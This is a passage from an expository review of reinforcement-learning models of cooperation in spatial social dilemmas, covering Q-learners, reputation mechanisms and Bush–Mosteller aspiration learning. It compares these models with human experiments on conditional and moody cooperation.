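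Mathematicians study almost the same growth rule under the name bootstrap percolation, in which an inactive site becomes active once at least two of its four neighbours are active. *Sharp Metastability Threshold for Two-Dimensional Bootstrap Percolation* (Holroyd, 2002) describes how a growing cluster becomes almost certain to fill the grid once it reaches a critical size. A longer side is more likely to touch another active site, which lets the next row fill. On the lattice, defectors act as these sites when they cooperate while exploring. At ε = 0.01, a defector does this in 0.5% of rounds, so a patch with sides of 20 agents gains such a neighbour on any given side about once every ten rounds.

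At that rate, a patch would cover the 100 by 100 grid within a few thousand rounds. But when Zhao and colleagues started a simulation from a round patch at c = 0.5, they took snapshots of its expansion after 3 million, 10 million and 40 million rounds. The mean preferences therefore indicate the direction of growth but not its speed. Growth is slow, probably because many defectors outside the patch do not yet have these preferences and have to learn them when the border reaches them.

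### Why the same settings can end in defection

Zhao and colleagues pictured two runs with the same parameters, p = 1 and c = 0.525. Cooperation declined in both, and small clusters of cooperators formed. In one run the clusters grew and merged until cooperators dominated the grid, while in the other the clusters vanished. Zhao and colleagues compare this to nucleation, as with the threshold players, because the outcome depends on whether compact clusters survive the decline. They argue that cooperation cannot survive once every agent is in state 0 or 1, because agents prefer to defect in both states.

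Exploration complicates this explanation. A grid of 10,000 agents has 20,000 pairs of neighbours, and about once every two rounds, both agents in some pair explore and cooperate at the same time. Each then has one cooperating neighbour and is in state 2. If agents in the defecting population had the final preferences of the successful run, these pairs would keep cooperating and could grow into patches, so defection would not last.

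The Q-tables in the failed run must therefore have been different, most likely with a preference for defection in state 2 as well. Agents in the successful run learned to cooperate among cooperators, while those in the failed run had too little experience of cooperative surroundings to do so. The two outcomes are therefore not just different arrangements of the same conditional cooperators. Zhao and colleagues did not publish the Q-tables of a failed run in this study, but they did for their later reputation model.

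### Three uses of reputation

Three models from 2026 give each agent a reputation. In the model of Zhao and colleagues, the reputation of an agent's neighbours determines how much their payoffs count in its reward. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation*, let reputation influence how often an agent explores. In *Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule*, an agent's own reputation is part of its reward. The models also differ in what agents can respond to and what the researchers published:

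| Model | What the agent observes | Published Q-values |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Number of cooperators, including itself | All states, for both outcomes |
| Li and colleagues | Own last action | Two average preferences |
| *Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule* | Own last action | None |

Only the first model can therefore show whether agents learn to cooperate more readily when more of their neighbours do.

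### Neighbours' payoffs and local reputation

In the model of Zhao and colleagues, an agent's reputation lies between 0 and 1, rising by a fixed step when it cooperates and falling by the same step when it defects. An agent's reward is a weighted average of its own payoff and the average payoff of its four neighbours. The neighbours' payoff has weight w, which is their average reputation, and the agent's own payoff has weight 1 − w. In a single round, cooperating brings a higher reward than defecting when w exceeds 4b/(1 + 5b), or about 0.55 at b = 0.45.

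Agents that keep cooperating reach a reputation of 1, and agents that keep defecting fall to 0. With such neighbours, w equals the share that cooperate, and the single-round gain from cooperating at b = 0.45 is:

| Cooperating neighbours | w | Gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.45 |
| 1 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 0.50 | −0.04 |
| 3 | 0.75 | +0.16 |
| 4 | 1 | +0.36 |

As with punishment, the reward itself favours defecting among defectors and cooperating among cooperators. Agents learn from this reward, and above the threshold that Zhao and colleagues derived, it is higher for cooperating. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless write that reputation promotes cooperation here without directly rewarding it, since the payoffs of the game stay the same.

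Populations reached full cooperation up to b = 0.42, whereas plain six-state learners fell into full defection at about 0.18. At higher values of b, cooperation collapsed abruptly. Near the collapse, the same settings could lead to two stable outcomes; at b = 0.47, for example, f_C ended either at about 0.8 or close to zero. In the successful runs near this point, cooperation almost disappeared at first, then recovered after around 100,000 rounds or more as patches of cooperators grew.

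At b = 0.45, Zhao and colleagues published the Q-values for both outcomes:

| States | High cooperation | Low cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 and 2 | Agents divided between the two actions, with more preferring cooperation in higher states | Nearly all agents prefer defection |
| 3, 4 and 5 | Agents consistently prefer cooperation | Agents divided about equally |
| Mean ΔQ | Positive in states 2 to 5 | Negative in all states |

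In the high-cooperation outcome, the mean preferences meet the criterion for full reciprocity, although some agents prefer cooperation even when most of their neighbours defect. In the low-cooperation outcome, the share of agents preferring cooperation also rises with the number of cooperators. This is not reciprocity, because agents rarely visit states 3 to 5 and their preferences in those states mostly come from the random starting scores.

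The contribution of future rewards is harder to judge. Zhao and colleagues built a simplified theory in which agents respond only to the single-round gain from cooperating. It reproduces the abrupt collapse at about b = 0.45 and the dependence on history, so the changed reward is enough to produce both. In the simulations at b = 0.42, however, agents cooperated only when the learning rate was low and the discount factor high, so the changed reward alone was not enough to make them cooperate.

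A further simulation could separate the two influences by giving all agents the same fixed w, which would make the single-round gain equal in every state. If ΔQ still changed sign, and the design recorded the agent's own action separately, the neighbours' responses would be the likely cause.

### Exploration that depends on reputation

Li and colleagues use the weak dilemma and reputations from 0 to 100. An agent explores more if its reputation is below its neighbours' average and less if it is above:

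ε_i = ε₀^(1 + tanh[η(R_i − R̄)/100])

Here R_i is the agent's reputation, R̄ is its neighbours' average, and tanh keeps the adjustment between −1 and 1. With a baseline rate ε₀ of 0.02 and η = 1, an agent 50 points below its neighbours explores in about 12% of rounds, and one 50 points above them in about 0.3%. When a parameter δ is above 1, agents with a low reputation gain more reputation by cooperating, and those with a high reputation lose more by defecting.

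Both mechanisms raised cooperation, and combining them raised it most. In the main simulations, reputation was also part of the reward, with a weight θ of 0.6, which gives agents a direct reason to cooperate. But adjusting exploration still helped at θ = 0, where the reward was the game payoff alone, so a changed reward cannot explain that part of the effect. With adjusted exploration, agents with a low reputation try cooperation more often, and those with a high reputation defect by accident less often.

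None of this is learned reciprocity, because an agent's state contains only its own last action. Li and colleagues report that as δ rose above 1, the average preference for cooperating (ΔQ) increased after an agent had cooperated and decreased after it had defected, so agents became more inclined to repeat their last action.

Li and colleagues also examined agents that switched to cooperation and kept it up for at least two more rounds. With both mechanisms, many of these agents had three or four cooperating neighbours, whereas without them most had few. Cooperative neighbourhoods are more common in a more cooperative population, so this difference alone doesn't establish that agents cooperate conditionally. To correct for this, researchers would have to compare how often agents sustain cooperation when they have many cooperating neighbours and when they have few.

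At intermediate values of θ, the population formed a stationary chessboard of cooperators with high reputations and defectors with low ones. At θ = 0.6, b = 1.5 and δ = 3, cooperating raises an agent's single-round reward by 0.14 if all its neighbours defect but lowers it by 0.66 if they all cooperate, so the incentive is the reverse of reciprocity. About 97% of cooperators' neighbours were defectors, and agents mostly kept their roles from round to round. At θ = 0.9, cooperating earns the higher reward whatever the neighbours do, and almost all agents cooperated.

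### Reputation in the reward

*Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule* adds reputation to the reward without changing exploration. Reputation rises by one point after cooperation and falls by one after defection, within a range from 0 to 100. The reward is a weighted sum of the agent's payoff and its own reputation, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

reward = (1 − β) × payoff + β × reputation

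Cooperation increased with β at every dilemma strength tested. At β = 1 the game payoff no longer counts, and an agent earns more by cooperating whatever its neighbours do. The agents are responding to this changed incentive. They cannot learn reciprocity because their table has only two states.

The effect disappeared when the learning rate was close to zero, because the scores hardly changed. It also disappeared when γ approached 1, which the researchers suggest is because distant rewards then obscure the immediate advantage of a good reputation. At γ = 1, if rewards are positive, the scores can also grow without limit instead of settling.

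The study attributes the higher cooperation to stronger network reciprocity, since cooperators formed larger clusters as β increased, though these had less regular borders than clusters among imitators. It also reports the probabilities that agents kept or changed their actions. At β = 0.3, for example, cooperators were more likely to keep cooperating when α was 0.1 than when it was 0.3. These probabilities are averaged over all neighbourhoods, so they measure how persistent cooperation was but not whether it depended on the neighbours.

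### Reputation as something agents observe

Reputation could support reciprocity more directly if agents observed it and based their actions on it. In indirect reciprocity, an agent that helps one partner gains a good reputation and receives help from others. Agents cannot respond to reputation in the two models where they see only their own last action. Zheng and colleagues note the same limitation in most reinforcement-learning studies of public goods games, including those with rewards and reputation.

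Geng and colleagues analysed learners that meet in pairs, without a lattice, and see the other player's reputation with probability q. Cooperation earns a good reputation and defection a bad one. With the lattice payoffs, cooperating with partners in good standing and defecting against the rest is stable if:

γq > b/(1 + b)

At b = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, agents need to see their partner's reputation only about 10% of the time. In the simulation, agents that began by always defecting learned to cooperate with partners in good standing. However, the simulation fixed their defection against partners in bad standing, so they learned only half of the conditional rule.

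Learning the whole rule may be harder. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) describes a 2021 study of Q-learners with public reputation labels in which cooperation arose only when some agents had fixed strategies or the reward included an additional bonus.

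## Comparison with people

Zheng and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning could explain human cooperation, trust and fairness within a single framework. For this to explain cooperation on a lattice, people must respond to their neighbours roughly as the agents' learned preferences predict, and must have learned these responses from payoffs. Experiments partly support the first claim, but the second is much harder to establish because people cooperate conditionally within a few dozen rounds, and even in games they play only once.

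### Conditional cooperation in a single round

In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) studied 44 students in Zurich who played a public goods game in groups of four. Each student had 20 tokens. Every token contributed to the group's project paid 0.4 tokens to each member, so the contributor lost 0.6. Each student filled in a table of how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others, from 0 to 20. In each group, one randomly chosen student's table determined that student's contribution, so the answers could cost real money.

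| Pattern in the table | Students | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional: contributes more when others do | 22 | 50% |
| Free riding: contributes nothing in any row | 13 | 30% |
| Hump-shaped: roughly matches the others up to 10 tokens, then contributes less | 6 | 14% |
| Other | 3 | 7% |

Only four students matched the others' contributions exactly, and most conditional cooperators contributed somewhat less than the others. *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hausladen, Engel and Schubert, 2026) cites a later meta-analysis with similar shares of 61.3% conditional cooperators, 19.2% free riders and 10.4% with a hump-shaped pattern.

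These tables look like Q-tables, with one row for each level of cooperation by others, but they could not have arisen in the same way. The students played only once, so they could not learn from earlier payoffs or expect anyone to repay them. A Q-learner trained on this game would contribute nothing in every row, because it would lose 0.6 on each token it contributed, whatever the others did. The students' conditional cooperation is therefore closer to what Sobel calls intrinsic reciprocity, unless they were following habits from repeated dealings outside the laboratory.

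The same applies to the hump, which Zhao and colleagues linked to Q-learners that exploit tolerant neighbours. But a student in a one-round game has no reason to consider how tolerant the others will be later.

### Experiments on lattices and networks

Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, placed 169 volunteers on a 13 by 13 lattice, where each took one action per round towards eight neighbours. Two cooperators earned 7 cents each, a defector earned 10 cents from a cooperator, and all other payoffs were zero. This is the weak dilemma at almost the same strength as in Mangold and colleagues' simulations. After every round, the players saw their neighbours' actions and earnings. The same people played all three parts in order:

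| Part | Neighbours | Rounds | Cooperation at the start | Cooperation later | Players classed as conditional cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | Fixed | 47 | Above 50% | About 20% | 125 |
| Control | Reshuffled every round | 60 | About 20% | About 20% | 92 |
| Experiment 2 | Fixed | 58 | 32% | About 20% | 91 |

With fixed neighbours, people who had just cooperated were much more likely to cooperate again if many neighbours had cooperated. People who had just defected ignored their neighbours or even cooperated slightly less when more of them had cooperated. This is moody conditional cooperation. Cimini and Sánchez (2014), in *Learning dynamics explains human behaviour in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks*, write it as two probabilities of cooperating, where x is the share of neighbours that cooperated:

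after cooperating: r + px  
after defecting: q

By their count, at least five independent experiments found this pattern.

Averages hide large differences between people. In experiment 2, 33 players always defected and six always cooperated. The number of conditional cooperators is less certain, because this group seems to include most players who neither mostly cooperated nor mostly defected. The group was about as large in the control part as in experiment 2, although players responded to their neighbours very differently in the control part.

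Grujić and colleagues also tested whether players in the experiment imitated their neighbours. More than 70% of actions were consistent with copying the highest-earning neighbour, but many matches occur by chance when there are only two actions to choose from. When the researchers randomly rearranged the players' positions in the data, they found about as many matches. This weakens the case for imitation models, including Nowak and May's, but doesn't support any particular kind of learning.

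Fixed lattices and networks made little lasting difference to cooperation. *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (2010) describes an experiment with 400 students on lattices of 16 players with four neighbours each. Fifteen groups kept their positions for 25 rounds, and ten changed positions every round. *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (Grujić, Röhl and colleagues, 2012) reanalyses these data and notes that people cooperate substantially less in such experiments than theoretical models predict. *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments* (Suri and Watts, 2011) compares five networks of 24 people, from separate cliques to a random network, and finds no significant difference in average contributions.

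Q-learners resemble people in these experiments in two ways. A larger share of them prefers cooperation when more neighbours have cooperated, and they cooperate without forming obvious clusters. The resemblance does not extend to moodiness. On average, ten-state learners among tit-for-tat players did not learn a moody rule, and the moodiness of six-state learners comes from the way their design counts cooperators.

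The similar cooperation levels, about 20% among people and 29% among ten-state learners, are also weak evidence, because the people had twice as many neighbours and played for different payoffs.

### Learning from payoffs alone

A simpler learner can produce the moody pattern without observing its neighbours at all. In the Bush–Mosteller model, which dates from 1955, an agent has no table of situations, only a probability p of cooperating. After each round, it compares its payoff r with a fixed aspiration level A, the payoff it regards as good enough. The difference determines a stimulus s between −1 and 1:

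s = tanh[β(r − A)]

The sensitivity β controls how strongly the agent reacts. A positive stimulus makes it more likely to repeat its last action, and a negative one makes it less likely:

| Last action | New p if satisfied (s ≥ 0) | New p if dissatisfied (s < 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | p + (1 − p)s | p + ps |
| Defected | p − ps | p − (1 − p)s |

Ezaki, Horita and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin*, simulated such agents on a 10 by 10 lattice with R = 3, T = 5, P = 1 and S = 0, averaging each agent's payoff over its four games. The following example uses these payoffs with A = 0.5 and β = 0.4, for an agent whose p is currently 0.5:

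| Cooperating neighbours | Payoff after cooperating | New p | Payoff after defecting | New p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 2 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.69 | 3 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 0.80 | 4 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.88 | 5 | 0.03 |

The agent's only information is its own actions and payoffs, but its behaviour would look like conditional cooperation to a researcher who plotted its next move against its neighbours' last moves. After cooperating, it cooperates again with a probability that rises from 0.40 to 0.88 as more of its neighbours cooperate. This happens because the neighbours' cooperation raises the agent's payoff, and a higher payoff reinforces whatever the agent has just done.

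After an agent defects, the same process makes it more inclined to defect. The fall from 0.40 to 0.03 is steeper than in the human data, but agents that defect usually have a low p already. If p is 0.1, it falls only to 0.08 with no cooperating neighbours and to 0.01 with four. Ezaki and colleagues also made agents carry out the opposite of their intended action 20% of the time. With these errors, the actual cooperation rates are about 25% and 20%, so the rate barely changes with the number of cooperating neighbours, as in people.

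In the simulations, cooperation declined for about 20 rounds and then levelled off, as in the experiments. The moody pattern appeared when the aspiration level lay between S and P and β was not too small. It also appeared on a random network and in groups of five, and it changed little when up to half the players always defected. Ezaki and colleagues compared the shape of these patterns with those in published experiments, but did not fit the model to individual decisions.

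The explanation requires an aspiration level between S and P, but the 169-player experiment used the weak dilemma, in which S and P are equal. If A equals both, a single update still raises p after cooperation and lowers it after defection when some neighbours cooperate. But mutual defection then produces no stimulus, so agents no longer learn to keep defecting among defectors. Simulations with that experiment's payoffs would test whether the explanation still holds.

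### Apparent and explicit conditioning

A Q-learner that observes how many of its neighbours cooperate can switch from defection to cooperation as soon as that number changes from zero to four, without first receiving a new payoff. A Bush–Mosteller agent has only one probability of cooperating at a time, and its neighbours' actions affect its next move only through the payoff it has just received. It therefore appears to cooperate conditionally but has no explicit rule for doing so.

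Most experiments cannot separate the two, because people see their neighbours' actions and also receive the resulting payoffs. Researchers could separate them by hiding the actions and reporting only earnings, or by showing people the actions of neighbours who had not affected their earnings.

Experiments that reshuffle players come close to such a test. In the control part of the 169-player experiment, people saw the actions of the neighbours who had just determined their payoffs, but would probably face different neighbours in the next round. The Bush–Mosteller formulas do not depend on whether neighbours stay, so the agent in the example would behave the same way as with fixed neighbours, whereas people behaved differently. Grujić and colleagues conclude that conditional cooperation arises from direct reciprocity, which is pointless when neighbours keep changing.

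People also adjusted as soon as the rules changed. Cooperation stayed near 20% throughout the control part, then started at 32% when neighbours became fixed again. The players knew about the change before they had earned anything under the new rules. Bush–Mosteller agents and Q-learners cannot use an announcement because they change their behaviour only in response to payoffs.

Horita, Takezawa and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement learning accounts for moody conditional cooperation behavior*, make the opposite comparison. They divided 200 students into groups of four and reshuffled half of the groups every round. Students in the reshuffled groups saw what their new partners had done in the previous round, but those actions were mostly taken in other groups and so had generally not affected their own payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, these students did not cooperate more with partners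 who had cooperated, which is what we would expect if they learned from payoffs alone.

In a public goods game with the same students, however, contributions were still weakly correlated with the new partners' previous contributions (r = 0.21, compared with 0.55 in fixed groups). Learning from payoffs would not directly produce such a response. The correlation may partly reflect the decline in everyone's contributions over the rounds.

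### How well aspiration learning fits

Cimini and Sánchez asked which learning rules could sustain moody conditional cooperation. They gave each of 1,000 agents its own values of p, q and r and let the agents revise them over 10,000 rounds, using the payoffs of the lattice dilemma with b = 0.5. Imitation produced no stable set of values, and its outcome depended on the network but was often full defection. Best response always led to full defection.

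Only reinforcement learning kept the values stable and independent of the network. Agents cooperated in about 30% of rounds, or 25% when a fifth of the population always defected. The values also agreed with researchers' estimates from two large experiments.

This result explains how moody behaviour could last, but not how it begins, because every agent started with a moody rule. Ezaki and colleagues add that the update rule soon makes p and r equal. The probability of cooperating after cooperation is then p(1 + x), so any outcome except full defection is automatically moody.

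The two models also differ in their aspiration levels. Cimini and Sánchez obtained their main results with a level between P and R, and considered a level below P questionable. Ezaki and colleagues could not reproduce the human pattern with a level between P and R, and needed one below P. Although both models reproduce moody cooperation, they therefore cannot both be correct about how people judge their payoffs.

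Horita and colleagues fitted models to individual decisions instead. Students played 20 rounds of each game. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating cost 5 yen per partner and gave each partner 10 yen. In fixed groups, students cooperated more after their partners had cooperated, regardless of their own last choice. They were also more willing to cooperate after cooperating themselves, but no more responsive to others, so this moody pattern differed from the one on lattices.

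The researchers compared two conditional rules with two learning models, Bush–Mosteller and Roth–Erev. Roth–Erev keeps one score for each action and favours the action with the higher score. In the table below, a lower AIC (Akaike information criterion) means a better fit after a penalty for extra parameters. The last two columns, calculated from the published likelihoods, show the typical probability that a model assigned to the action a student took, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

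| Model | AIC, fixed groups | AIC, reshuffled groups | Typical probability, fixed | Typical probability, reshuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperation | 2,423 | 2,279 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Moody conditional cooperation | 2,037 | 1,869 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Bush–Mosteller | 1,901 | 1,522 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Roth–Erev | 1,899 | 1,611 | 0.61 | 0.66 |

The learning models fit better than the moody rule, but only slightly better in fixed groups. In the public goods game, the moody rule fit fixed groups best, and the learning models fit reshuffled groups slightly better.

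Part of the learning models' advantage may come from capturing students' habits. Each model used the same parameters for all students, and the two conditional rules used only the last round. The learning models also carried forward each student's earlier choices, so after a few rounds they could predict defection for a student who nearly always defected. This would explain why their advantage was largest in reshuffled groups, where students did not cooperate conditionally. A fairer comparison would let the conditional rules differ between students too.

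The fitted aspiration level supports this interpretation. It was below the smallest possible payoff, so every outcome reinforced the simulated student's last action, and the payoff affected only how strongly. This is yet another aspiration range, and the moody pattern mostly disappeared in this range in Ezaki and colleagues' simulations.

Ezaki and Masuda (2017), in *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity*, tested whether the Bush–Mosteller model also predicts when a fixed network helps cooperation. They placed 100 agents on a ring for 50 rounds and either kept their positions fixed or reshuffled them every round. With two neighbours, fixed positions increased cooperation when each neighbour gained six times what the cooperator gave up (a benefit-to-cost ratio of six), but not when the ratio was two. The advantage shrank as the number of neighbours grew. This agrees with a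 human experiment by Rand and colleagues, in which a fixed network helped cooperation when the benefit-to-cost ratio exceeded the number of neighbours.

The usual Q-learning dilemma is also mild by these ratios. At b = 0.1, the ratio is 1.1/0.1 = 11. Horita and colleagues used a ratio of 2, equivalent to b = 1, and their students still cooperated conditionally in fixed groups. Plain six-state Q-learners fall into full defection at about b = 0.18, where the ratio is still 6.6. People therefore cooperate under much less favourable conditions than Q-learners do.

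### Rival explanations and newer tests

Zheng and colleagues concede that rival models may reproduce the same patterns, so even a close match with human behaviour would not show that people learn this way. They add that behavioural experiments have not sufficiently tested the basic assumptions of reinforcement learning, and call for systematic comparisons with the rival models.

Some rival explanations involve no learning. Fischbacher and colleagues explain the usual decline in contributions through stable preferences. If people contribute a little less than others do, and some contribute nothing, contributions fall from round to round. For example, if everyone contributed 80% of the previous average, an initial 10 tokens would shrink to about 1.3 by the tenth round. Grujić and colleagues reproduced the results of their lattice experiment reasonably well with a fixed mixture of cooperators,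 defectors and moody conditional cooperators. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (Gracia-Lázaro, 2012) used observed human behaviour in simulations and found the same outcome on very different networks. Models without reinforcement learning can therefore also produce outcomes that don't depend on the network.

Another rival explanation is that people combine self-interest with a wish to conform. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) applies a model of this idea to two experiments in which more than 600 people played for 52 rounds, one on a lattice and one on a network with unequal numbers of neighbours. The model reproduces two features of these experiments. People who conform also cooperate more when others do, but they are responding to what others did rather than to the payoff from cooperating.

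The most direct recent evidence comes from Hausladen and colleagues, who analysed 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people in repeated public goods games. They used inverse Q-learning, which assumes that people behave like imperfect Q-learners and infers the rewards that would explain their choices. Their version let each person switch between a cooperative and a defecting intention, each with its own rewards. Adding the second intention improved the predictions more than adding any further intention.

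About 21% of participants were "Switchers", who changed intention almost every other round. Their contributions were only weakly related to those of others (r = 0.14, compared with 0.41 for the remaining participants). Hausladen and colleagues argue that ordinary reinforcement learning does not explain such abrupt changes, because it adjusts scores gradually. On the lattice, however, a small change in a Q-value can reverse an agent's action, so abrupt behaviour alone does not rule out Q-learning. The method assumes Q-learning from the start, so it cannot confirm that participants learn this way. The rewards it infers also need not equal the money earned, whereas plain lattice learners are rewarded only with their own payoffs.

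*Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* reports an experiment in which 2,118 people played with fixed partners. The odds of cooperating were about four times as high with a tit-for-tat partner as with one that chose at random, and the difference grew over the rounds. Q-learners similarly come to cooperate among tit-for-tat neighbours.

However, the odds were also about 2.6 times as high with a partner that always cooperated. A fully trained Q-learner would defect against both this partner and the random one, because neither responds to its actions. Bush–Mosteller agents would cooperate more with the generous partner, because cooperating with it yields a high payoff. People who repay kindness or fear retaliation would also cooperate more with it, and the cooperation rates alone cannot distinguish these motives.

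### Dozens of rounds and millions

People and Q-learners also differ greatly in how much experience they have:

| Study | Players | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Horita and colleagues | People | 20 per game |
| Grujić and colleagues, lattice of 169 | People | 47, 60 and 58 |
| Ezaki and colleagues | Bush–Mosteller agents | Usually 25 |
| Ezaki and Masuda | Bush–Mosteller agents | 50 |
| Cimini and Sánchez | Agents revising moody rules | 10,000 |
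| Ku and colleagues | Q-learners | 2 million |
| Zhao and colleagues, punishment model | Q-learners | At least 10 million before measurement |

A person who took ten seconds per round would need about 230 days without a break to play 2 million rounds. In 50 rounds, a Q-learner with five states and two actions would update each of its ten scores only five times on average, so at the usual learning rate almost 60% of each score would still come from its random starting value. The learner would take its less preferred action only about once in four 50-round games. The reciprocal preferences in the published Q-tables therefore cannot describe what people learn during an experiment.

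A higher learning rate would shorten training, but it destroys cooperation between two Q-learners. Better starting scores are a more plausible remedy. People may come to an experiment with preferences formed over years of repeated dealings, which would explain why many cooperate conditionally in a game they play once. The long simulations would then represent those years. But people do not spend them playing one game with the same four neighbours, so researchers would also have to show in simulations that preferences learned in varied situations carry over to a new one.

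Kulkarni and Brunswicker (2024), in *Learning Nudges for Conditional Cooperation*, illustrate the difference in time scale within a single model. They used Bush–Mosteller agents as stand-ins for people in 25-round public goods games and trained a deep-learning agent to encourage them to contribute. The deep-learning agent trained for 4 million steps, while the Bush–Mosteller agents started afresh in each game and adapted within its 25 rounds. Total contributions rose by 8% to 9%.

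To test Q-learning on a human time scale, researchers could fit a Q-learner to the first half of each person's decisions, with starting scores estimated from the data, and predict the second half. They could compare its predictions with those of a Bush–Mosteller model and a conditional rule that also varies between people. If the Q-learner predicted best only because of its starting scores, that would be evidence that people acted on preferences they brought to the game rather than on what they learned during it.
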